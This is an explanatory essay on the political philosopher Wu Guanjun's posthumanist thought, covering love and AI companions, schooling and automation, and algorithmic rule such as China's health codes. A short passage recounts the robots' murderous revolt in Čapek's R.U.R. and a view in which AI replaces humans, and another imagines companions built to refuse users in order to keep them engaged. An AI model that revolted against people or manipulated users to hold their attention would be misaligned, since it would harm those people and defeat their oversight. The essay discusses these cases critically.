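# Wu Guanjun on Common Life in a Posthuman Era: Love, Labor and Politics

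## The author, the book and the ideas behind it

Wu Guanjun (吴冠军) is a political philosopher at East China Normal University in Shanghai. His Chinese-language book 《后人类纪的共同生活》, *Common Life in the Posthuman Era*, is about love, labor and political community once machines can act as companions, workers and decision-makers. "Posthuman era" (后人类纪) is Wu's name for a period in which humans are no longer the only actors, or the central ones. The idea comes from posthumanism, a philosophical movement whose members deny that humans are the measure of all things or have a fixed essence that sets them above other beings.

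### From Lacan to technopolitics

Wu took his doctorate in philosophy at Monash University in Australia. He is now dean of East China Normal University's School of Politics and International Relations and runs the university's Singularity Institute and its research team on AI governance, according to his staff profile, *Wu Guanjun*. A technological singularity usually means the point past which machines improve faster than people can follow, but Wu's circle uses the word "singularity" more loosely. At a conference he led in December 2023, participants discussed climate change, AI, great-power competition and the American-led decoupling in technology as "singularities", according to China Daily's *Experts debate AI, climate change and global tech wars*.

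Wu's earlier subject was psychoanalysis. In *The Great Dragon Fantasy* (2014), written in English, he analyzed contemporary Chinese thought using the ideas of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Lacan held that a person becomes a subject only by entering an existing language and social order, and that doing so leaves a lack that desire keeps trying to fill. Since Lacan thought nobody was ever complete, someone who starts from his account does not picture technology as disturbing a complete, self-governing human being.

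By about 2021 the order of his interests had changed. *Guanjun Wu's brief CV*, from the University of Göttingen, lists technopolitics first among his research fields and Lacanian psychoanalysis last. Technopolitics is the study of how technology shapes who holds power and who counts politically. He was interested in love and shared life well before AI, though. An older profile from East China Normal University lists *The Hauntology of Love and Death* (2008) and *The Philosophy of Living Together* (2011) among his books.

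### The book and its date

*Common Life in the Posthuman Era* seems to have first appeared in 2018, from the Shanghai Literature and Art Publishing House, although some sources give 2023. The earlier date fits better with East China Normal University's list of Wu's recent works, which includes three books from 2021 to 2024 but not this one. This is weak evidence, since the list is only a selection.

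If the 2018 date is right, Wu wrote the book about four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he had a different kind of AI in mind. The news stories he cites in *The Posthuman Condition and Chinese Educational Practice* (Wu, 2019), an article from the same period, concern a Go program that beat its predecessor 100 games to none, software that wrote earthquake reports, and factory robots at Foxconn. So whatever he wrote then about machine companions was a forecast. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can test that forecast, but it may also concern systems that his categories do not fit. Other philosophers have since applied the term "posthuman" to newer machines. Wang (2023), for example, in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问*, linked the arrival of a "posthuman era" civilization directly to ChatGPT.

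Wu reaches an audience beyond his specialty. In *姜宇辉：在践行中找到人生的意义* (2024), a newspaper interview in 读品周刊, Jiang Yuhui, a philosopher in the same school, credits Wu and Lan Jiang of Nanjing University with making difficult texts entertaining and easy to read. Jiang Yuhui reasons that perhaps 20 people read an academic paper, while 200 attend a lecture and 20,000 watch the recording.

Wu continued the project in three later books. *Falling into the Singularity: Political Philosophy in the Anthropocene* (2021, second edition 2023) adds the ecological crisis, which Wu also discussed in articles on China's relation to the Earth's ecosystem and on whether humanity can cooperate as one civilization. *From Metaverses to Quantum Realities: Towards a Posthumanist Political Ontology* (2023) turns to ontology, the theory of what exists. *See You Again, Sapiens: Techno-Politics and the Posthuman Condition*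 (2024) is, judging by its subtitle, the closest of the three to the earlier book.

The account of Wu's views below is based on the abstract of the 2019 article, his university profiles and his public remarks, not on the full text of any of his books or articles. Arguments that go beyond these sources are marked as reconstructions.

### What "posthuman" means

The last character of 后人类纪 comes from geology. Sun Zhouxing, a philosopher at Tongji University, has complained that writers confuse two units of geological time, 纪 (period) and 世 (epoch). According to Xinmin Weekly (2021), Sun explained that humanity lives in the Quaternary Period, which geologists divide into the Pleistocene and the Holocene, the latter beginning 11,700 years ago. The Anthropocene (人类世), an idea Sun traces to the geologist Aleksei Pavlov in 1922, would be another epoch. But because humans emerged during the Quaternary,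 some people would rename the whole period 人类纪, the human period. Adding 后 ("after") to that name implies a break on a larger scale than the Anthropocene.

This is best read as an analogy. Sun can point to concrete, plastic, carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and radioactive elements from bombs and nuclear waste as physical traces of the Anthropocene in the ground and the air. No comparable traces mark a posthuman period, so the term's meaning has to come from philosophy.

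*Posthumanism a navigation aid for educators* defines posthumanists as critics of the founding assumptions of classical humanism. In classical humanism, the human being is rational and independent, stands apart from animals and things, and ranks above them. Critical posthumanists respond that humans and nonhumans are entangled. According to Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, they tend to argue for "flat" ontologies, accounts of what exists that do not put humans at the top, an idea the philosopher Rosi Braidotti expresses in the motto "we are all in this together".

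Despite its similar name, transhumanism is nearly the opposite of posthumanism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings by biological, technical and cognitive means, so the human stays at the center. *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* (2023) describes posthumanism as drawing attention to a crisis of humanism, and transhumanism as humanism's heir. If an implant doubled a person's memory, a transhumanist would see a better human, while a posthumanist would be more likely to ask why anyone should rank beings by how much they remember, and whether the person and the implant are two separate things.

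In *Technological Singularity and Its Limitations* (2024), Dai Yuchen, who works in Wu's school, divides the field into "transhuman-ism", "posthuman-ism" and "post-humanism". Dai's abstract doesn't define these terms, but the hyphens suggest a reading. "Transhuman-ism" is the program of enhancement. "Posthuman-ism" would be a doctrine about the posthuman, a being or condition that succeeds the human. In "post-humanism", the prefix applies to "humanism", so the doctrine ends, while human beings may carry on exactly as they are.

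On that reading Wu belongs mainly with the third. In the 2019 abstract he asks whether education is "merely a humanist enterprise", which is a question about a doctrine. But the term "posthuman era" fits the second better, since a period after the human sounds like an event in the world. Many writers in the Chinese debate understand it that way. Li and Wang (2020), in *Post-human Social Landscapes and Artificial Intelligence*, observe that most posthumanists see technology as the key to a posthuman society. They distinguish three versions of that society, based on automated industry ("Industry 4.0"), cyborgs, and a technological singularity.

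Dai criticizes all three positions by drawing on the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek and on Lacan, whose ideas are also part of Wu's own background. Dai defends a "subject of negativity" as the solid kernel of human existence that remains after the fall into the singularity. Roughly, people are subjects because they never coincide with any description of themselves, and no list of abilities captures this gap. If Dai is right, a machine could match every human ability and it would still be an open question whether it was a subject. This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to combine Lacan with a flat ontology, because humans appear to have this gap, while cameras and chatbots appear to lack it.

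### The anthropological machine

Wu's political ideas owe much to the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, whose best-known book, *Homo Sacer: Sovereign Power and Bare Life*, Wu translated into Chinese. In a later book, *The Open*, Agamben used the term "anthropological machine" for the practices by which societies define "the human" by excluding some beings from it. These practices follow a series of steps that people repeat.

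First, somebody draws a line between human and nonhuman. Agamben argues that no fact of nature determines where it goes. He cites the eighteenth-century naturalist Linnaeus, who described other animals by their features but wrote only the old maxim "know thyself" next to *Homo*. This classification defines humans as the animals that recognize themselves as human, which is nearly circular.

The machine then excludes some beings from the category of the human, and these are not always animals. In its ancient form, people regarded slaves and barbarians as animals in human shape. In its modern form, the line divides humanity itself, as when the Nazis treated Jews as nonhuman.

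Those outside then lose protection, which is the subject of *Homo Sacer*. The title refers to a figure in Roman law whom anyone could kill without committing murder. Agamben calls such a life, stripped of legal and political standing, "bare life".

The following is a reconstruction of how this might carry over to AI. Philosophers have most often used language and reason to set humans apart, and machines now produce both. Wang describes the resulting worry well. Humans see themselves as the only conscious animals, able to speak, think and reason, and they wonder whether AI will take their throne. One response is to change the criterion and say that only feeling, or only real understanding, sets humans apart. A reader of Agamben would see this as the anthropological machine starting up again, because it draws a new line between human and nonhuman.

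But the last step is harder to apply to AI. Agamben's argument has force because the victims were human and had everything to lose. A chatbot on the wrong side of the line loses nothing unless it has interests, and the concept of the anthropological machine gives no reason to think it does. The concept works better as a warning about people. If a society bases human standing on reasoning or useful work, the people whom machines outperform at both are the next candidates for exclusion. This version requires no claim about machine minds. It also counts against the adversarial model, which pictures humans and AI as rivals, because that model depends on the same line.

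### Has the posthuman era arrived?

Wu assumes that a posthuman era is coming. In the 2019 abstract he writes of "the coming posthuman condition", and at the 2023 conference he said that AI, together with climate change and great-power competition, could "fundamentally change what it means to be human or 'intelligent'".

Wei Meng and Ma Delin, two philosophers in Xi'an, make the most detailed case against announcing a posthuman era. Wei and Ma (2026), in *An Investigation of Cyborg's Survival from the Perspective of Technological Phenomenology*, do not name Wu, but they criticize the growing number of scholars who declare that the era is already here. For Donna Haraway, Katherine Hayles and Braidotti, who founded the field, "posthuman" was a perspective on how humans and technology evolve together. Wei and Ma argue that adding "era" turns this into a claim that the process has reached a mature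 form and that human existence has fundamentally changed. They think this claim would be true only if two conditions were met, and that neither is.

Daily life would have to be different in kind. Wei and Ma argue that each technical age has a dominant system, and that today's is still the digital media of the smartphone age, which the new technologies depend on to reach the public. Their example is the Rabbit R1, a 2024 AI gadget that promised a new way of using computers but turned out to do much the same as a phone's voice assistant. They also cite the driverless taxis of Beijing and Wuhan, which raised doubts about safety and privacy, led taxi drivers to boycott them, and could not fully replace ordinary cabs even where they ran.

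The basic philosophical categories would have to change too. Wei and Ma deny that people now live in virtual space, which they see as a space of "I think" and not a world of "I act". They also deny that machines have become subjects with whom humans can have a reciprocal relation, since AI systems wait for instructions and serve human purposes. They say chatbots that "resurrect" the dead disappoint their users because the imitation turns mechanical as soon as the conversation calls for a white lie or a tactful way out of an awkward moment.

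Some of this is now out of date. Wei and Ma submitted the paper in May 2025, and the failure of one gadget in 2024 is weak evidence of what AI has done to daily life by the end of 2026. The remark about white lies was doubtful even then, since language models easily write tactful untruths. That AI waits for instructions also matters less now that an agent can work for hours on a single one. The point about purposes holds up better, because somebody still has to set the agent's task.

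These critics call the announcement of a posthuman era technological optimism that hides real harms: people lose the habit of imagination, experience shrinks to what a screen can show, and lives grow more alike. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Wu, who spoke at the same conference of "existential challenges" as well as opportunities.

Wu's position also allows a reply to Wei and Ma on the main point, though he does not make it himself and it is reconstructed here from the 2019 abstract. There he recommends an "actor-network" framework and counts nonhumans among the actors. In actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped to develop, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens, even if it has no consciousness or purposes of its own. Latour's well-known example is the speed bump, which slows drivers down as a police officer would. By this standard,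 Wei and Ma are wrong to test whether machines are subjects. It is enough that machines already change what people do, which Wei and Ma grant. In their own history of the cyborg, the smartphone exerts a kind of control over its owner in turn, and a person who writes with generative AI is no longer the system's absolute master but one module in it. Wu also calls the posthuman era "coming", so his argument does not require it to be complete.

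But if a speed bump is an actor, then humans have never been the only actors, whether in 2018 or in ancient Rome, and there is no new era to announce. Wu could narrow "actor" to things that converse, judge and decide. That would make the era new, but it would also bring back Wei and Ma's question of whether machines really do those things or only carry out what people want. A more promising answer is to date the era from the breakdown of the anthropological machine. On this view, nonhumans have always acted, but the old reasons for treating humans as the only ones who count, that they alone speak and reason, are no longer believable. The posthuman era would then be a change in how humans understand themselves, and sales of AI gadgets would be poor evidence for or against it.

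## Love and labor when machines can be companions and workers

In *Love Revolution and Algorithmic Revolution*, Wu (2022) observes that many people now expect AI to solve human problems, while humanists have long treated love as the answer to both human survival and how to live well. He thinks love is itself in crisis and that AI can do nothing about it. He also notes that "ai" is the Mandarin word for love (爱). The essay's subtitle runs from "platform capitalism" to "post-humanism", so he probably has dating apps in mind at least as much as talking companions.

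### Why matching does not cure the crisis

Wu does not say in the abstract what the crisis is, but other writers describe one that fits. According to Jacobin's *Dating in the Age of the Algorithm* (2025), dating apps make money from disappointment as well as desire, and thrive on keeping users searching. Guo Jianan (2024), in *爱的算法殖民化*, starts from the same contrast as Wu and adds that matching systems change how people choose partners as well as predicting whom they will like. Someone who mostly sees highly ranked profiles may form tastes from them, which the system then learns from.

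But people also keep score without any algorithm. Li Yawen, Cai Pan, Zuo Shijiang and colleagues (2025), in *“量化”爱情*, studied what they call a calculative mindset in Chinese matchmaking. People turn themselves and others into numbers, and a woman with 7 points looks for a man with 7 points. The psychologists trace this to relational mobility, the freedom to start and end relationships, and suggest that scores reduce the mental effort of choosing. If they are right, critics cannot blame the whole crisis on AI. Wu's point still holds, and these findings may even strengthen it, because an app that offers more candidates gives people more reason to keep score.

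### Lacan and Badiou on love

Wu's view of love draws on the theories of Lacan, whom he studied in his early training, and the French philosopher Alain Badiou, whom he defends in a separate article. The discussion below reconstructs how these theories apply to apps and companions.

Lacan separates need, demand and desire. A hungry baby needs milk, and its cry is a demand for both milk and the love of whoever brings it. Milk ends the hunger, but no amount of milk can prove the love, and Lacan uses "desire" for what remains unsatisfied. Adults can likewise list what they want in a partner, but every item is a demand, and someone who meets them all still doesn't satisfy desire.

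Lacan also said that to love is to give what one does not have. Roughly, a lover offers their own incompleteness to another person. In *Love, Psychoanalysis, and Leftist Political Ontology*, Tutt (2016) reads love in Lacan as an ethical procedure that cuts through "imaginary servitude" to others. In this servitude, people are attached to a self-image that they need others to confirm, and love loosens that attachment.

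For Badiou, love begins with an event that nobody could have derived from the existing situation. Two people meet by chance, one declares love, and they spend years building a life from the point of view of two rather than one. Badiou calls this the "Scene of Two". Quintero-Herrera (2022), in *Love in Badiou*, connects the theory with Lacan's claim that there is no sexual relationship, meaning that no formula makes two people fit together. For Badiou, this is why love takes work. In *In Praise of Love* (2009), he attacks the dating site Meetic for posters that promise love without chance or suffering.

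Wu came to Badiou through Hegel. In *The Idea of Love between Hegel and Badiou* (2019), he discusses the feminist critic Zhang Nian, who uses Hegel's master-slave dialectic, in which two people fight for recognition until one submits, to criticize Hegel's praise of love, in which people find themselves in each other. Wu prefers Badiou, who keeps the praise of love but rewrites the dialectic, and Wu calls this a path to emancipation. Badiou himself might not go that far, since, as Van Laeken points out in *What’s Love Got to Do With It?*, he insists on treating love and politics separately.

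### A partner made to measure

By these definitions, dating apps do less harm to love than Badiou's complaint suggests. A match computed from two profiles is not an event, but the person who turns up for the date may be boring or fascinating for reasons no questionnaire covered. Badiou also holds that most of love comes after the meeting, and an app only arranges the meeting, much as a village matchmaker would.

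AI companions are a harder case because there is no other person in the relationship. A companion fitted to its user's preferences meets the user's demands, but for Lacan, meeting demands does not address desire. He also describes love as giving what one does not have, whereas the companion gives attention, which it has in unlimited supply. It confirms the user's self-image because the user likes that. Hegel's master has the same problem. The slave's recognition is worth little to him because the slave cannot withhold it.

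A designer could respond by building a companion that sulks and sometimes says no. But if the refusals are there because they keep users around longer, they are just a cleverer way of fitting the companion to the user.

Zhai Yejun (2024), in *选择"爱"*, distinguishes people from machines somewhat differently, arguing that humans can decide without full knowledge and so begin a new relationship, while digital life only combines and judges. As a claim about novelty, this is now weak, since AI systems find mathematical proofs that no human had found. It works better as a claim about risk, because a person who declares love too early can be humiliated, while a companion app, so far as anyone knows, has nothing to lose.

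Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is a good illustration, though not one Wu chose. *But why Her?*, by Ramirez, Clark and Gupta, outlines the rise and fall of the film's romance between Theodore Twombly and Samantha, his AI operating system. After a few setup questions, Samantha is ready to suit him. Theodore's former wife tells him, more or less, that he wants a wife without having to deal with anything real. By the end, Samantha is also in love with 641 other people, and then leaves. Samantha at first fails Lacan's and Badiou's definitions but later comes closer to meeting them, because Theodore can no longer tell what Samantha wants and Samantha no longer exists to suit him.

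The definitions therefore rule out the fitted partner, whether or not it is a machine. This matters for Wu because a posthumanist can hardly say that love is reserved for humans. Piaskowski (2026), in *Posthuman Love in Her and Ex Machina*, gives a similarly posthumanist reading of the film, in which feeling, technology and bodies produce the emotion together, leaving no place for humanism's self-contained person.

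Wu ends the abstract of his 2022 essay by saying that people now face three kinds of "black box", a system whose workings nobody can see from outside. He does not list them there. One guess, based on Lacan's theory, is that they are the algorithm, the other person, and oneself, since for Lacan people do not know their own desire either. If so, people who use a matching system are using one black box to understand the other two.

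### Companions and loneliness

Shen Yifei (2026), in *情感经济的理论谱系与中国语境*, observes that people in China can openly buy companionship from AI partners and virtual lovers, while paid chat services charge by the minute for the feeling of being understood. This feeling used to be a by-product of buying something else. Jie Wu (2024), in *Social and ethical impact of emotional AI advancement*, calls ties with AI companions "pseudo-intimacy".

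Surveys on whether AI companions replace friends are easy to misread. Suppose that 30% of the people in a hypothetical survey had used AI as a companion and 90% had at least one close friend in person.

At least two thirds of the 30% who used AI as a companion would have a close human friend, even if everyone in the 10% without one used it this way. For these users, AI would not have replaced friends altogether, although it might have taken some of the time they would have spent with them.

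If the same survey found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, this would be only weak evidence that AI friends make people lonely. They might do so, for instance by taking up people's evenings. But loneliness might also lead people to turn to AI, or a third factor, such as a move to a new city or depression, might cause both. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time or, better, randomly assign some of them to use an AI companion and compare them with the rest.

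The main objection to a gloomy view of AI companions is that they help isolated people, and experiments support it. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. They followed some users for a week and found that the relief recurred each day.

Wu's best reply is that his argument is about love, which is different from relief from loneliness. A week is also too short to show whether someone used to a partner designed to suit them becomes less patient with people who aren't, as Lacan's theory would lead us to fear. The reply is sound, but it means that loneliness among users can't support the theory any more than their comfort can undermine it. And nothing in Lacan or Badiou gives a reason to take a machine companion away from a widower who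 has nobody else to talk to.

### Schooling as a bad investment

Wu approaches automation through education. His 2019 article on the posthuman condition and Chinese schooling begins with the anxieties of Chinese families, citing news stories about mothers who scream over homework, surveys of suicidal thoughts among pupils, and studies of what families spend on education. He argues that the deepest cause of these anxieties is AI, which rapidly raises the risk of "investment on education".

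"Deepest cause" seems too strong. Several of the studies Wu cites date from 2009 and 2010, when researchers were already documenting anxious pupils, unemployed graduates, and the risks of paying for a degree. No AI system of that time could have threatened those graduates' job prospects. The weaker claim, that AI makes an already risky investment riskier, is enough for his argument.

To illustrate the risk with numbers that are not Wu's, suppose that schooling costs a family 400,000 yuan and raises the child's pay by 40,000 yuan a year, so the family breaks even after 10 years. If the skill keeps its value for 30 years, the extra pay comes to 1.2 million yuan and the family gains 800,000. If machines take over the skill after 8 years, the extra pay is only 320,000 yuan and the family loses 80,000.

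A family does not know which case it is in. If only these two are possible, and a yuan in 2056 is worth as much as a yuan today, schooling pays on average as long as the chance of the 30-year career is above 1 in 11. With a discount rate of 5% a year, and the whole cost paid at the start, the long career yields about 215,000 yuan, the short one loses about 141,000, and the chance of a long career has to be about 40% for the family to break even. Parents with one child also cannot average over many bets. Anxiety is therefore a reasonable response, even when the expected return is positive.

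### Young workers in exposed jobs

Wu wrote when the threat came mainly from factory robots and specialized software. Some later evidence is consistent with what he expected. According to ShanghaiTech University's *AI 变革背景下的中国教育现代化* (2026), an analysis of large data sets refutes the belief that a higher degree protects people from being replaced by AI. The university subjects with the highest entrance scores are the most open to substitution because they follow rules, while people who work with their hands or provide emotional support are better placed. The analysis measures exposure to AI, not jobs already lost. Less schooling doesn't protect workers either. According to the same note, AI is replacing low-skilled jobs, and poorly educated rural workers could suffer most. Emotional support work also seems less safe given the market in AI partners that Shen describes.

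Payroll records give more direct evidence of what has happened. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used data from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for firm-wide shocks. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The economists suggest that AI substitutes more easily for the codified knowledge people gain from formal education than for what they learn on the job. If they are right, the skills that families paid for through formal education lose value first.

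Humlum and Vestergaard, by contrast, found little disruption in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours about two years after ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be true, since a firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. But both concern much weaker AI than that of late 2026, so the Danish result in particular offers little reassurance now.

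The usual objection is that new kinds of work appear. Susskind (2026), in the Gresham College lecture *Education*, describes generative AI as part of a far longer history of technological disruption, and earlier disruptions did not end in mass idleness. Wu has a good reply, although he does not give it in the abstract. His argument depends on how long a particular skill lasts, not on how many jobs there are. Even if jobs were plentiful, someone who had to retrain every 8 years could lose money on every course at the prices above.

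### What lifelong education means

In Wu's view, education in the posthuman condition will either end or become lifelong. Lifelong education in his sense means that people should go on learning outside school, but it also requires two radical renewals of how people educate.

In one, a posthumanist framework of actor-networks replaces the linear framework of "progressivism and representationalism". Representationalism is the view that knowledge is an accurate picture of a world outside the knower. Judging by the word "linear", progressivism here seems to mean that a learner climbs from one stage to the next. In an actor-network, a pupil who works out a proof with a teacher, a textbook and a chatbot produces the understanding together with them, and there is no final stage to reach.

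In the other, "intra-actions" among all actors, including nonhumans, replace the one-way instruction by which adults discipline children. The word comes from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, whom Wu cites. In an intra-action, the parties become what they are through their relation, whereas "interaction" suggests that they exist separately before they meet. On this view, teaching also changes the teacher, and a child who shows a grandparent how to use an AI model is educating as much as any school does.

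Wu's proposal differs greatly from the advice in the ShanghaiTech note, which is to train "super individuals" who can work with AI and have a distinctive sense of beauty and meaning. That advice still treats education as an investment and changes only what to invest in, while Wu's proposal changes what education is for. But it gives a family no guidance on what to do with its 400,000 yuan, and a parent could fairly complain that a new ontology of learning will not get anyone a job.

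### A life without a job

What should give life meaning when nobody needs a person's work? Wu's 2019 references cover the main proposals of the time, but they don't show which remedy he favors. They include Bill Gates on taxing robots, a manifesto for accelerating technology beyond capitalism, and Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, a source of the fear that AI will create a "useless class". That term would trouble a reader of Agamben because it ranks people by their usefulness.

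Chinese Marxists have attacked the term on other grounds. Jiang Hongqun, in *无产阶级会沦为无用阶级吗?*, argues that machines push workers out only because capital and labor are opposed, and that the class with no future use is the bourgeoisie. Wang Shuixing (2021), in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思*, holds that AI creates no value and so cannot make the working class superfluous. However, Wang infers the facts from the theory, arguing that to admit AI could replace human labor completely would be to deny Marx's labor theory of value. Even if only human labor creates value in Marx's sense, firms would not have to hire humans.

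*AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗?* (2018), by the Fudan University economist Kou Zonglai, is more practical. Kou sees three ways forward: do what AI cannot do, work in markets too small to justify developing AI for them, or make labor a need in itself, a benefit to the worker rather than a burden. Small markets offered more protection in 2018, when engineers had to build a new system for each task. A general-purpose model can now serve a market of ten customers at almost no extra expense. Kou says the third way is possible only after society resolves the conflict between social production and private ownership.

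Wu's own answer seems to be learning. He ends the education article by rereading pre-Qin thought, the Chinese philosophy of Confucius, Mencius and others from before 221 BCE, with the help of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. His references include Yang Guorong's essay on learning and becoming a person (为学与成人). He probably means, though this is a reconstruction, that people learn in order to become someone, so learning still has a purpose when it no longer earns them anything.

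Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026), in *社会生产的自动化及其后果*, give a reason to doubt that this is a safe place to retreat to. Automation, they argue, has spread from producing goods to producing meaning. AI does people's homework, writes their papers and makes their art, so anyone who left the factory for poetry would still face automation. Hu and Wang's less serious objection is to words like "posthuman", which they count among the unintelligible terms philosophers use to attract attention.

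This need not be fatal to Wu's argument. People still play chess although computers have beaten the best players for decades, and nobody can understand a proof on a student's behalf. But a love of learning does not provide an income, so somebody has to pay for the time people spend learning.

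## Political community, algorithmic rule and living alongside machines

Whether anyone should pay people to keep learning is a political question, and governments now leave parts of many such questions to software. Algorithmic governance means that states or platforms use data and automated decisions to sort, steer or rule people. A welfare office may use it to pick which claims to investigate, and a platform may use it to choose whose posts people see.

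The argument below about deliberation, speed and exclusion is a reconstruction, not a summary of Wu's political essays. It draws on Agamben, actor-networks and biopolitics (the study of how governments manage the life and health of populations), which the University of Göttingen lists among Wu's research fields. The facts about China's health codes come from other researchers and the public record.

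### From argument to sorting

People who deliberate can ask for the reasons behind a decision, dispute them and try to persuade others. When a city council debates who should get scarce housing, for example, residents can argue that illness should count for more than years on the waiting list. Once the council turns its answer into a score, someone still has to decide how much each factor counts, but that now happens in a design office, and applicants see only their scores.

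Language models could reopen the argument, since they can explain a rule to anyone who asks and help people put a complaint into words. In *The Technical Opportunities and Democratic Challenges of Large Language Models*, Liao accepts that they make political participation faster and more tailored to the individual, but thinks their opacity and skewed values make political discourse less objective and consensus harder to build. The tailoring may itself be a problem. If 1,000 residents each discuss the housing plan with a model that adapts to them, they may all become better informed without having talked to one another.

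Speed adds to the difficulty. The French theorist Paul Virilio used the word "dromocracy", from the Greek for a race, for a society in which power belongs to whoever controls speed. The idea could apply to automated decisions. Suppose a system reviews 10 million people overnight and wrongly restricts one in a thousand. By morning, 10,000 people need a correction. An appeals office with 100 staff who each settle 20 cases a day needs five days to clear them. If the system makes another 10,000 errors every four days, the office never catches up, even though 99.9% of the decisions are right.

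Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, would instead place AI inside an existing community and have it work at that community's pace. As Tang puts it, "You do not race against a motorcycle. You ride the motorcycle." This is good advice for a housing plan, but it is harder to follow in an epidemic, because the infection spreads while people deliberate. People can still debate the rules in advance and let machines apply them quickly, but then the speed of appeals matters as much as the quality of the debate.

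### China's health codes

From February 2020, Chinese cities and provinces issued residents a health code, a colored QR code on a phone. People typically entered their identity number, address, symptoms and recent travel, and the system checked these against official records. Zhang Ying and Ma Yingying (2023), in *健康码*, a teaching case from Peking University, describe how the code merged databases of different origins and formats, and credit it with making epidemic control more precise and efficient. People with a green code could pass. Yellow and red usually meant quarantine, stricter for red, though the rules varied by place.

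A station guard checked the color of a traveler's code instead of asking questions. The guard did not have to know where the traveler had been, and often could not have explained why the code was yellow.

But people with some discretion of their own stood between the health code's algorithm and residents. Yu Sun and Wilfred Yang Wang (2022), in *Governing with health code*, worked through the app step by step and read the documents behind it. They regard the code as a new social infrastructure that expresses the power of the party-state, but they reject the idea that this power was monolithic. *When Grid Meets Web* describes a sudden transfer of authority down to urban subdistricts and neighborhood organizations, which a rapid build-up of technology then reinforced.

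The system failed people in at least two ways. It gave some people the wrong code. *Digital geographies of the bug* (Yu, Brady and Zhao, 2022) examines bugs in China's contact-tracing systems as a case of algorithmic governance. Others, many of them old, had no smartphone and so no code. Zhang's *Media Representations of Chinese Elderly Digital Refugees* finds that the media portrayed them as helpless and angry "digital refugees" left behind by the times. That portrayal makes the problem look like a fault of old age, when officials had made a phone a condition for boarding a bus.

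Chen, in *"Remainder" to "Community"*, calls people whom digital governance leaves behind "remainder life". In arithmetic, a remainder is what is left when a number does not divide evenly, and the term suits people whom nobody set out to exclude. Their situation differs from Agamben's bare life. An old man who cannot board a bus because he has no health code is treated unjustly, but the law still protects him against murder. The remedy can also be mundane. In November 2020 China's State Council told local authorities to accept alternatives to the health code, such as paper certificates.

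Agamben's theory fits a different episode better. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red health codes to more than 1,300 depositors of rural banks that had frozen their savings. Some of the depositors had come to the city to demand their money. The health-code system could identify these depositors, and officials used a public-health rule to suspend their freedom of movement for a reason unrelated to health. The authorities later punished five officials.

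Even so, exclusion is only part of the record. Sorace (2025) points out in *Life First* that China mobilized state and society for nearly three years to protect life, and that observers did not always see this as a negative use of state power. The negative view that now prevails in the West took shape after the protests of November 2022. Agamben, who published an essay called "The Invention of an Epidemic" in February 2020, is a poor guide to this effort to protect life. His theory offers no way to weigh the people a restriction harms against those it keeps alive, so anyone who applies it to health codes needs another principle for that.

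### Against the adversarial model

The adversarial model (对抗性模型), in which either humans or AI must master or replace the other, depends on three assumptions: that humans and machines form two separate sides, that intelligence is the measure of both, and that only one can be at the top. Wang Xingfu of Fudan University raised a worry over ChatGPT that depends on the same assumptions, namely that humans will lose their throne.

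Agamben's idea of exclusion may explain the rivalry, although this too is a reconstruction. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) and derives from a Czech word for forced labor. In the play, the artificial workers revolt and kill almost everyone. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from 1942, were meant to be reassuring. Under them, a robot must not harm humans, must obey them, and may protect itself only when this conflicts with neither duty. A reader of Agamben would recognize these as rules for a slave, a being that looks human and does human work but whose existence counts last. People who can imagine a capable machine only as a slave will tend to see its independence as a revolt.

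This plausibly explains why stories about AI take the form they do. It doesn't show that the stories are false, since a fear with a bad history can still be justified.

Wu's alternative, the actor-networks in his 2019 abstract, is much less definite. He names no institution there to represent or restrain machines, no rights for AI systems, and no duties for their makers. Judging by the abstract, he proposes a change of attitude, along with an educational program.

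His public remarks since the release of ChatGPT add little. His remarks at the December 2023 conference are too general to show whether he thinks people should trust large language models. There is a little more evidence of his views on capital. According to East China Normal University, he published an article in December 2022 on the "Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Technocene". People who call the present age the "Capitalocene" blame capitalism, rather than humanity as a whole, for the ecological crisis. Someone who takes that distinction seriously would presumably ask who owns a language model, as well as how humans relate to it. But the article is about ecology, so this is only an inference.

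The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, whom Wang Xingfu discusses, has a more political proposal. Feenberg sees technology as a place of struggle, and wants the people it affects to have a say in how it is planned, built and controlled. They can do this by taking part in design, by debating in public, or by adapting a technology after its release. Had Chinese cities followed this advice, older people without smartphones would have tried out the health code before its launch, and every district might have had a counter where residents could get a wrong record corrected. The proposal is compatible with Wu's philosophy but does not depend on it, since a city can open such a counter without deciding whether the health code is an actor.

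### Inner life, ownership and control

In *人工智能与国际关系学*, Peking University international relations scholars Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun (2025) want to put the human back at the center. They define humanity by benevolence (仁) and wisdom (智), where wisdom means judging what is fitting at a particular time and place, without a fixed standard. They argue that AI imitates both without inner experience of either. A diagnostic system may recommend the best treatment in the kindest words without feeling the patient's pain. In their view, AI also lacks the free will to choose its own values, which makes it "human-like but not human".

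Tang and Pang have more in common with Wu than this conclusion suggests, because they also refuse to measure people by intelligence. They mainly criticize their own discipline, whose theorists usually model states and leaders as pure calculators. Tang and Pang call this figure the "point-mass person" (质点人) and say that AI has suddenly made it real. Engineers now have to correct it with feedback from ordinary, flawed humans.

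Tang and Pang do, however, draw a new line based on inner experience. Agamben's readers would distrust it as they distrust the old ones, but their suspicion seems overdone here. A line based on feeling includes infants and people with severe dementia, whom a line based on reasoning might exclude. The riskier part of Tang and Pang's definition is the capacity to reflect on oneself and improve, because not every human being has it.

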